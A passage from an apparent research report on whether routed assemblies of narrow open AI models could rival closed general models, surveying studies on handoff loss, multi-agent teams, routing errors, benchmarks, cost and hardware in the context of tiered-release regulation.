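One proposal for regulating AI reverses tiered release. Regulators would approve each specialist service, in fields such as materials science or virology, and developers would erase dangerous knowledge or restrict it to users with security clearance. Anyone could develop and publish the "glue" models that connect the services. These would be language models of modest ability, trained to call the specialist services but without deep specialist knowledge of their own. Developers could show compliance by using approved training data and zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a claim is true without revealing the underlying information. The aim is to limit dangerous abilities without giving a few companies control over everyone's assistant. Governments would still have to monitor computing hardware to stop people from training or running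 unapproved models.

A glue model would still be general. It would have to understand requests in any field, write instructions and learn to use new tools, and outsiders could ask it for help with almost anything, so it would meet the test for generality that El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour. It would not be an expert, though, and Aguirre's scheme puts a model that is strong only in generality in the same lenient tier as a protein predictor. Whether a strict tier allowed glue models would therefore depend on whether it restricted all broad models or only those that are also experts.

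Developers can remove one subject from a model's training, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Removing every specialism would be much harder, because ordinary and specialist knowledge overlap. To brief a medical worker model properly, a glue model may need to know that kidney problems affect a drug's dose.

Training the glue model on records of its practice with the specialist services may teach it the subject it was supposed to lack, because those records contain the specialists' answers. Developers could exclude the answers from what the model learns to predict, but it would still have to read them. Without subject knowledge, the glue model would also struggle to judge the answers. It could check arithmetic and formatting, or ask another service for a second opinion, but it would probably miss a confident mistake in virology.

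### The untested combination

The experiments leave one important combination untested:

| | General workers | Narrow workers |
|---|---|---|
| General controller | Su and colleagues, *COLLATOR*, Liu and colleagues | HuggingGPT, for the most part |
| Narrow controller | The Avengers' lookup table comes closest | None of these experiments |

A proper test would use workers that score close to chance outside their own fields and questions that need more than one worker. Researchers would compare several controllers with the same workers, such as a selector with fixed prompts, a glue model and an ordinary general model. They would also have to test each controller without any workers, because a general controller that answers most questions itself would make the assembly look better than it is.

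The selector would probably do well on questions that belong to one field, as routers do now, but it would have trouble when one worker's output has to become another's input. A fixed prompt can give a protein predictor the input it needs only if a programmer has prepared for that kind of request. The glue model could write new instructions without being an expert in anything. If it performed nearly as well as the general controller, keeping strong general models closed would do little to stop people from assembling a broad assistant out of narrow ones. Training the controller need not take much compute, since the main reinforcement-learning run for COLLATOR took about 25 hours on one machine with four graphics processors.

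## Tasks that need several fields at once

A task needs several fields at once when the answer in one field changes the answer in another. Researchers often use "mixed-domain" for collections of questions from many fields in which each question belongs to only one, as Xiong and colleagues do for FusionRoute's tests. A router can handle these collections one question at a time. The paired questions in the test of LoRA adapters didn't need several fields at once either, because a system could have answered each question separately.

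The earlier question about a new compound, which had to be both safe to manufacture and patentable, is an example. The chemistry model picks the safest process, but the legal model finds that a competitor's patent covers it. The chemistry model then picks a second process, which needs a solvent that the factory's permit forbids. No model covers all the constraints, so each one proposes things that another has to reject. The legal model also depends on the chemistry model's output. Because a question about permits is full of chemical names, the chemistry model may treat it as a chemistry question and answer it, even though it is a legal one.

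### A five-step example

Take a task with five steps, each of which depends on the one before. Specialists carry out the steps and succeed 90% of the time. Each of the four handoffs between them preserves what the next model needs 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the assembly's chance of success is

0.9⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 48%

A general model that succeeds at only 88% of steps, but needs no handoffs, has a chance of

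0.88⁵ ≈ 53%

The specialists are better at every step, but the assembly is still worse overall. To match the general model, it would need handoffs that work 97.2% of the time or specialists that succeed 91.7% of the time. Longer tasks widen the relative gap, because each extra step adds a 2.3% relative advantage from the better specialist but a 5% loss from the handoff.

Checking and retrying change these figures a great deal. If a checker catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and allows one retry with the same chance of success as the first attempt, a specialist's step succeeds 97.2% of the time.

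| | Specialists | General model |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 48% | 53% |
| Checks on the steps | 71% | 83% |
| Checks on the steps and the handoffs | 83% | 83% |
| The same, with every failure caught | 94% | 93% |

Checking only the steps widens the gap, because the handoffs still fail as often as before. The specialists catch up when the checker also covers the handoffs, and pull slightly ahead if it misses nothing. But a bad handoff is hard to catch, since the receiving model has no information about what the message left out. A retry helps only if the second attempt can go differently, and a specialist that failed because the question was outside its field will probably fail again.

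### How much a handoff loses

The 95% in the example is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on how the system writes its messages. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to work out that two of the lamps indicate the right settings for the dials. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% with a note of at most 300 characters from the game's designer, so a short message can hold what a player needs.

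Liu then compared two ways of learning a game. In one, a single agent played eight times and kept the full record. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, leaving a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. The notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history, and after eight agents the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four attempts.

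Two variations show that most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When each new agent received the full record instead of a note, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. When the agents still received 300 characters, but the writer of each note could read the full record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence, revise the previous note or keep a structured list changed little.

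A system in which each specialist passes only its own summary to the next has the same flaw. A controller that keeps the whole record and writes every brief from it would avoid much of the loss, and access lists like the Conductor's can let a worker see all the earlier results. However, Liu's agents were copies of the same model and all had to learn the same thing. A chemistry model writing for a legal model also lacks the legal knowledge needed to pick out the chemical details that matter in law.

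### One model against several on the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect such losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single model has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a group of agents writes from *C*. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, implies that

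*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Rewriting the material *C* as messages *M* can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is also never higher than with *M*, because anyone who has *C* can write the messages and then do whatever their recipient would have done.

The argument assumes that the messages depend only on *C*. This is true when one model plays every role, as in Tran and Kiela's experiments. But a specialist also draws on its own training, so its message can contain information about the answer that the general model doesn't have. The inequality shows that communication can lose information, but not whether specialists' knowledge makes up for the loss.

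The argument is also about ideal readers that make perfect use of whatever they receive, whereas real models overlook things in long or confusing material. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that several agents can outperform a single model when that model uses its context badly or when the group uses more computing. Their experiments control for the difference in computing by giving both sides the same maximum number of reasoning tokens.

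They used multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. These came from FRAMES, which also featured in the ToolOrchestra tests, and from MuSiQue, where they kept only questions that need four linked facts. They compared a single model with five kinds of team. The closest equivalent to a single model is the sequential team, in which a planner splits the question, workers take the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The average accuracy over two open and two closed models was:

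| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single model | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The teams won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Many of the other differences are small and could be due to chance, and the single model used fewer reasoning tokens than the teams. An exception was MuSiQue, where debate beat a single Gemini 2.5 Pro by 44.8 to 41.2 with 2,000 tokens. But the single model scored 44.9 when prompted to weigh several interpretations before answering.

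With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single model got wrong. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single model's, and tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of the team's 124 losses, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

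Tran and Kiela tested their other prediction by damaging the context they gave to a Qwen model. With 30% of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, the single model still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, but the single model kept its lead. Even so, a cross-field task with a thick file of lab reports, contracts and regulations might degrade a single model's performance enough for a team to do better.

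### Teams that outvote their expert

Some systems let models discuss a task instead of passing results along a chain. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four models that had no assigned roles, talked for four rounds and then voted.

In the first set of tests, the researchers decided which model knew what. The tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after an accident, and its error is the total distance from the ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. In Student Body President, it ranks four candidates. One model received the information that the correct ranking depends on, and the others learned which model was the expert. Lower scores are better:

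| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one named expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one, so the discussion itself did little harm. The loss came from the three members who knew less.

In another version, which is closer to a task that spans fields, each model received a different part of the expert information and was told which model had which part. Compared with a single model that had all the information, the team's error was 110% higher on NASA Moon Survival and 42% higher on Lost at Sea. It was 17% higher on Student Body President, which is within the margin of error.

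The transcripts suggest that the models compromised with the expert when they should have deferred. In one discussion, the expert gave reasons for keeping a heating unit low on the list and refused to move it, and another member then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams did significantly worse the more their non-experts sought a middle position, and better the more they deferred. Larger teams also did worse. When software searched for a better prompt for NASA Moon Survival, it arrived at an instruction to copy the expert exactly, but the team's error was still 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert. The models in these tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are weak by current standards.

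The second set used stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five ordinary benchmarks. Teams that did not know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an oracle. Pappu and colleagues overstate this result by calling the oracle the teams' "best member" and by applying the percentages to teams that knew who the expert was.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Oracle |
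|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

When the teams were given the expert's identity, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks but fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of the oracle. Without that information, they did slightly worse than the best single model on four benchmarks and much worse on MATH-500. The researchers could name an expert for each question only because they knew which models had answered it correctly, which routers are poor at predicting.

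One advantage of compromise in the ranking tasks was that a member told to sabotage the team did little damage. A controller can avoid the voting problem by sending a question to one specialist and using its answer. But on a task that spans fields, the controller has to decide which specialist's answer takes priority when the chemistry and the law conflict.

### Specialists outside their field

A specialist can also give bad advice because the question only resembles the ones it knows. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, uses the term "transitive expert error" for the mistake real experts make when they apply sound reasoning from their own field to a problem that looks similar but works differently. Because the problem feels familiar, they remain confident, and they may do worse than a novice who knows to be careful. One of Mars's examples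 is Metcalfe's law, by which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. The rule made sense for telephone-style networks, where all connections are about equally useful, but investors in the dot-com boom applied it to internet companies, whose connections differed more in usefulness.

Mars describes two ways an AI system can send a question to an unsuitable specialist. The question's wording may mislead the router. For example, the router could send "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" to a computer-networking model when the user means a physical net. Or the pool may contain no suitable specialist, and the router has to pick one anyway. Asking several models doesn't necessarily help, because the same words can mislead all of them.

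Mars argues for this from psychological research on human experts, but presents no new results and describes a test as forthcoming. The analysis of AI focuses on the modules inside mixture-of-experts networks, so applying it to separate models requires a further inference. The proposed remedies, which are also untested, include treating disagreement between specialists as a warning, training specialists to recognise their limits, and adding a component that can decide that no specialist fits.

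Some experiments show how much routers can depend on familiar words. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), a router chose between a general model and several specialist adapters. It sent 93% to 97% of queries to the right specialist when they contained telltale terms, such as "grep" in a request for a computer command. Of 100 requests that needed a function call but didn't sound technical, such as finding a flight, it sent only one to the function-calling specialist. Most of the queries without telltale terms went to the general model, which is a fairly safe mistake, but a strict pool would have no general model to fall back on.

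In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a specialist model writes the answer while a general model predicts the same tokens. If their predictions differ by more than a set amount, the system uses the general model's token. A large difference can mean that the question is outside the specialist's field, but it can also mean that the specialist has knowledge the general model lacks. The method still needs a good general model.

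The second failure, a missing specialist, is likely in a pool of open models, given the gaps Ferdinan and colleagues found in sociology, history and the arts. They also scored the 28 disciplines in their survey from 0 to 3 on the availability of models, training data, methods and benchmarks. When they counted only public resources, the scores fell in the natural sciences and engineering, the life sciences and the humanities.

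### Tests that combine fields

Single models also do worse on questions that cross fields. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence, such as spectra and microscope images, from experts in chemistry, biology and materials science. On average, 28 models correctly answered 38.6% of the questions within one discipline and 32.0% of those that crossed disciplines. The cross-discipline questions may also be harder in other ways, so the gap may not come only from combining fields.

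Four models tuned for science averaged 25.0% on this benchmark, against 37.3% for 24 general ones, although the general group included much stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra. Han and colleagues also gave 11 of the general models web search and let ten of those run code. All 11 improved, but the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. With tools, models sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in almost half of those cases they had failed to reconcile the new information with the original evidence. A controller that combines specialists' reports has to do the same kind of reconciling.

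*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in sessions of several connected questions that draw on one to four of 20 scientific fields. Six large language models succeeded in 38.7% of single-field sessions with definite answers, 28.1% with two fields, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four. By this measure, nearly all of the drop came with the second field, though scores for individual answers kept falling with the third and fourth. Models did worse even on the first question of a multi-field session, when there was no earlier mistake to mislead them.

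Gong and colleagues also tested two mixture-of-experts models, which did much better than the rest, and suggest routing between specialised experts as a remedy. These two models are weak evidence for assemblies because their modules were trained together. Their success rate also fell by about half, from 82.1% with one field to 42.0% with four.

A model can know every fact a question requires and still fail to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes a small test of four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on questions that combined scientific facts and dates. Even when a model reliably knew every fact involved, it got 21% to 33% of the combined questions wrong. A controller of that size could fail in the same way when combining the specialists' answers, even if each answer was correct.

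Nobody appears to have tested routed specialists on *Science Edge Evaluation* or *XDomainBench*. Several projects come near the problem without testing it:

- *SciOrch* (2026) trains a controller to divide up hard science questions, but its workers are closed general models. In three of nine disciplines, the worker it called most was not the best on whole questions, partly because a model that is weaker overall can still be the best at reading a figure.
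- *MirrorMind* (2025) selects questions from Humanity's Last Exam that span two to six fields. Agents modelled on individual scientists each write a plan, and the system merges the plans. The agents get their expertise from the scientists' papers, not from specialist training.
- *MedRouter* (2026) combines real specialist models, all of them medical. It answered 332 questions correctly that none of its specialists had got right, so merging partial knowledge can work. But it also missed some questions after consulting a specialist that knew the answer.

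Two further benchmarks could support a direct test. *CORTEX* (2026) contains questions whose evidence lies in documents from two fields, and *IDRBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify and propose interdisciplinary research. Models tested on *IDRBench* still had trouble telling real integration of fields from a superficial combination.

*Experts are all you need* (Sridharan, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test of routed specialists. Its system, Comp-LLM, splits a question into parts and identifies which parts depend on others. It sends each part to the expert whose training data it most resembles, passes the answers to the parts that need them, and has a general model write the reply. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, tuned on 1,000 examples, splits the questions. Feng and colleagues describe routers that also split a query and send the parts to different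 models, but splitting and combining require extra calls.

Sridharan and colleagues built two sets of questions from existing benchmarks in different fields. One set has questions with independent parts, and in the other some parts depend on others. Comp-LLM was up to 11% more accurate than single models of similar size and roughly matched the largest model in the same family, which was 1.67 to 3.56 times bigger. The router sent about 1% of the parts to the wrong expert when it had two to four experts to choose from.

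This is encouraging for assemblies, but the experts are tuned versions of small general models from the OPT and Llama 2 families, which are now several years old. The larger models used for comparison come from the same families, so the comparison doesn't include a strong general model. Comp-LLM also uses a general model to handle any part of a task that resembles none of the experts' data, and to combine the results. A version limited to narrow models would need another way to do both steps.

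## How close assemblies come to a single general model

Nobody appears to have tested an assembly made only of open models against the best closed models of late 2026. An estimate has to combine studies that compare teams of models with single models on equal budgets, current scores for single models, and a few tests that give some indication of how well a pool of open models could perform. This evidence suggests that a combination of open models usually scores a few points higher than the best of them alone, but that the gap to the best closed models is much wider.

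### What a fair comparison needs

An assembly should be compared with a single model from the same time, and both should have the same tools. Closed models improve so quickly that beating an old one is little evidence that an assembly matches current ones. Wen and colleagues' mixture, for example, beat GPT-4.1 when GPT-5 was already available. Access to web search or a code interpreter can also decide the result.

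Equal computing budgets are harder to define. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could hold equal: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can match all six, so *PACE* counts a team's win only if the single model used at least as much of the chosen resource. If the single model ties or wins while using no more of it than the team, that rules out an advantage for the team.

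Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the problem with results from an earlier study of debate, averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark. A debate among five copies of a model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer from one model. But a majority vote over the five answers the copies wrote before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself lowered accuracy and used more computation than the vote.

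An assembly's score in its weakest field matters as well as its average. An assembly that scores 90 in nine fields and 10 in the tenth averages 82, the same as a model that scores 82 in all ten, but it is useless for any task that depends on the tenth. The best single models are uneven too. Lee's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths on Epoch's scale and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. This unevenness is much milder than that of an assembly with no specialist for a field.

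### Teams and single models on equal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single model that could vote over several answers or had a matched budget, and they did not win in 74% of comparisons. Teams had beaten one quick answer from a single model in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they no longer won when the single model could vote.

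Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the sample is not random. The only study with a positive average, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), found that debate and mixture-of-agents beat repeated sampling on MMLU Pro by 1.3 and 2.7 points respectively, with similar amounts of computation. These gains are consistent with the better results for merging answers, so a small benefit is possible.

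Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, ran a tightly controlled test on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They compared a Qwen model with 7 billion weights playing planner, executor and critic with the same model working alone as the executor. An automatic search improved the wording of the prompts for both setups, using about the same number of model calls for each.

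| | Solved, of 134 tasks | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, original prompt | 65.7% | 18.7 |
| Single model, improved prompt | 75.4% | 18.0 |
| Team, improved prompts | 76.9% | 32.2 |

The team solved two more tasks than the improved single model but made 1.8 times as many calls. In a second run, the team received two to three times as much computation as the single model, and both solved 73.9% of the tasks. On WebShop, a simulation of online shopping, the team scored lower than the single model (0.185 versus 0.245), though the difference could be due to chance.

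The planner and critic had little effect. The planner's advice changed the executor's next action only 14% of the time, and the search never found a planner or critic prompt that improved the results. The equal budget probably contributed, because the team used more calls per practice attempt and so got about half as many attempts. Dylan and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to larger models or to teams of different models, whose members may know different things.

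According to PACE, communication can be worthwhile if the models hold different information, if an outside check can reject wrong answers, or if the models make different mistakes. A pool of specialists seems to meet the first condition by design, but models used divided information very badly in a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Each saw some shared evidence favouring a wrong candidate and part of the private evidence favouring the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

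The test was designed to trap a weak model, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about current models. The failure occurred because all five copies mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases, and that cause is still relevant to specialists. In a smaller test of the third condition, pairing Llama with a Qwen model made their mistakes less alike, but voting improved by only 0.3 points.

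### Work that splits and work that does not

Averages over many tasks hide large differences between kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compared single models with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single models and the teams had the same tools, the same prompts and the same limit on total working rounds.

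| Benchmark | Single model | Best team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39% | −70% |

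Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change from using a team instead of a single model was −0.3%. Financial analysis splits well because, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example, agents can study different sources separately and a coordinator can combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't split. A single model looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, while a team gave the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary.

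Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single model could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark. Their formula explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide. If it holds, teams will help on fewer tasks as general models improve. The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single model for the same performance, so their large gain on financial tasks may shrink on an equal token budget.

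A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, limits how much faster a team can be. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and *s* workers divide it, the greatest possible speedup is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Five workers can finish a job 3.6 times as fast as one worker if 90% of it can be done in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this by having teams of up to five copies of a model write 20 related pieces of code. When the researchers assigned the pieces in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents chose their own pieces, the median was 0.88, slower than one agent, because they overwrote one another's files and worked on pieces out of order. On mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were 1.13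 times as fast.

These results favour assemblies in which a controller assigns the work, but they are discouraging for tasks that cross fields. In the example of the new compound, the chemistry and legal models have to take turns, so adding more models would not speed up their work.

Larger teams help when the parts of a task are independent and software can check them. *WybeCoder* (2026) splits the writing of provably correct programs into smaller goals. Giving more calls to one team of GPT-5 agents was better than starting a second team until the first had used about 1,200 calls. When agents worked in sequence, starting over became better after about 22 calls. On ordinary application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

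### Open and closed models in late 2026

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In the October version, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the highest-scoring open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 57 in October, and only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

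| Model | Weights | Index score | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 62 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 57 | $2 / $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 | $2 / $10 |

Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights when Artificial Analysis tested it, but promised them for November 4, so the best open model is about 16 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and further behind Fable 5.2. Even those two cannot reliably replace people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

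The size of the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests. Kimi scored 55 on the previous version of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced within a week of Kimi's launch. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this score put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Opus 5.5. The gap between open and closed models was 3 points on the old version and is 12 on the new one. The new version has a different mix of subjects, which could account for part of the increase. It also draws 60% of the score from tests with private questions or withheld answers, so another plausible explanation is that open models do relatively better on public tests, whose questions, or similar ones, may have been in their training data. Most of the evidence on open assemblies comes from public benchmarks and may be too favourable for the same reason.

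*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, comes closest to measuring the upper limit of what a pool of open models can do. In one of its tests, models look for errors in mathematical research. The best open model found 51.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. Six open models together found 526 errors, or about 73%, compared with 555 for GPT-6 Astra.

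Here combining models closed most of a large gap. But finding errors suits a pool unusually well, because the errors each model finds add to the total. The pool's figure is also a kind of oracle score, so a working assembly would still need to separate real errors from false alarms.

Open models get their best result on a cybersecurity benchmark. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), models work through several stages to produce a database query and a rule for detecting an attack. Different open models led at different stages, with a large Qwen model ahead at the first, a GLM model at the second, and Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at the third. The best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each of the five measures, and the best open and best closed scores both averaged 0.88 across them.

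An open assembly might not score 0.88. Each figure is the highest of many, so luck partly determined which models came first, and nobody ran the stages as one system with handoffs. The typical open model also did worse than the typical closed one on four of the five measures.

Open models do less well on specialised scientific work. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-image analysis tasks. All 11 closed models beat all eight open ones, which ran on local machines. With the analysis procedure written into the instructions, the best closed model scored 0.994 and the best open one 0.845. Without it, they scored 0.949 and 0.658, so the gap almost doubled. A planning controller could recover part of this loss by writing the procedure for its workers, but it would need to know how to analyse brain images.

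*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) found a smaller gap on tasks for building scientific software tools. Claude scored 0.786, and the best of 21 open models scored 0.707. Claude attempted each task once, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

Trained controllers and the better routers have beaten the best single model in their pools by about two to four points on mixed benchmarks, including LLMRouterBench. If an open assembly built around Kimi K3.1 Pro gained that much on the Intelligence Index, it would score about 50. That would match Gemini 4 Argon's score in October but leave the assembly seven points behind GPT-6.2 Sol. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks use different scales. The gain could be much larger on tasks like error-hunting, and there might be none on long sequential tasks.

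### Two baselines for judging a tier

How much an assembly matters for tiered release depends on what people would use without it. Today they can download an open general model, so an assembly gives them only its improvement over that model. Under a strict tier, new open general models would not be released, and the assembly would have to work without one. It would score lower but add more to what people could otherwise do.

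Suppose there are ten equally common fields. A closed general model scores 60 in each. Open specialists score 75 in the fields they cover. In the other fields, the assembly falls back on an open general model that scores 50 or, under a strict tier, a limited controller that scores 20.

| Fields with a specialist | Average, with an open general model | Average, strict tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 42 |
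| 6 | 65 | 53 |
| 8 | 70 | 64 |

With an open general model as a fallback, an assembly needs specialists in four fields to match the closed model. Under a strict tier, it needs specialists in eight and still scores only 20 in the other two. The strict tier lowers the average most when specialists are scarce, and Ferdinan and colleagues found such gaps in real pools. The figures exclude tasks that span several fields, which would hurt the strict-tier assembly more because any missing field can spoil the answer.

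A strict tier adopted now would not bring about that situation at once, because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. If new open general models stopped appearing, that lag would grow for as long as closed models kept improving. In the first years, people could still use an older general model as the controller and as the fallback in fields that no narrow model covers. The strict-tier column would become more accurate as the older models became obsolete.

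### Cost, speed and who could run one

Open models no longer have a clear price advantage over cheap closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 11 points higher on the index. Sol also roughly equals GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Kimi produced 150 million tokens on the older index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An assembly that makes three or four calls to a model like this will usually cost more than one call to a better closed model.

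Smaller open models can still be much cheaper. In May 2026, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. The open GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 for $3.73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 for $20.68, so five runs of GLM-5.1 would cost less than one of Sonnet. But the scoring software gave any two of GLM-5.1, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6-Plus the same verdict 78% to 80% of the time, so a panel of them would probably gain less than three independent models.

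Sequential handoffs also make users wait. Kimi generates about 77 tokens per second, so a 2,000-token reply takes about 26 seconds, and a chain of five such replies takes more than two minutes, not counting any searches or checks.

The hardware needed depends mainly on model size. K2-Horizon's files take about two bytes per weight, or 18 gigabytes for the 7-billion-weight model, about 70 for the 32-billion-weight model and 758 for the 375-billion-weight flagship. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At two bytes per weight it would take about 6,000 gigabytes, or 1,500 if compressed to half a byte per weight.

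| User | What they could run themselves |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a good home computer | Models with up to about 7 billion weights, probably one at a time |
| Small company or university group with a server | A few models with around 30 billion weights |
| Large company or government agency with a cluster | The largest open models, along with specialists |

A hobbyist could build something like the Avengers, whose ten small models take up about 180 gigabytes at this rate. They fit on an ordinary disk, but the computer would have to swap them in and out of its graphics memory, which makes switching between models slower. The Avengers performed comparably to GPT-4.1 in May 2025, so home users with newer small models could do better but would still be far from the frontier. Users in the last row could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an assembly gives them only the extra few points.

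Developers that train their own specialists can also merge them into one model instead of running several. K2-Horizon's flagship began as five specialists, trained separately for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Merging their weights took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. Running all five separately would take almost 3,800 gigabytes, compared with 758 for the merged model. These specialists, too, started from one general model.

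People without their own hardware can pay by the token to use hosted open models and connect them with a short program. They can replace a model by changing a name in the code. However, the host has some of the control that developers give up when they publish weights. Users who want to avoid that oversight have to run the models themselves and are limited to those that fit on their hardware.

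## Routers in commercial products and marketplaces

Most people who use a router did not build it. They type into a chat window or send requests to one company's service. Four well-known products of this kind draw on very different pools:

| Product | Owner | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat Omni (October 2025) | Hugging Face | More than 100 open models |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT (August 2025) | OpenAI | A few of OpenAI's own closed models |
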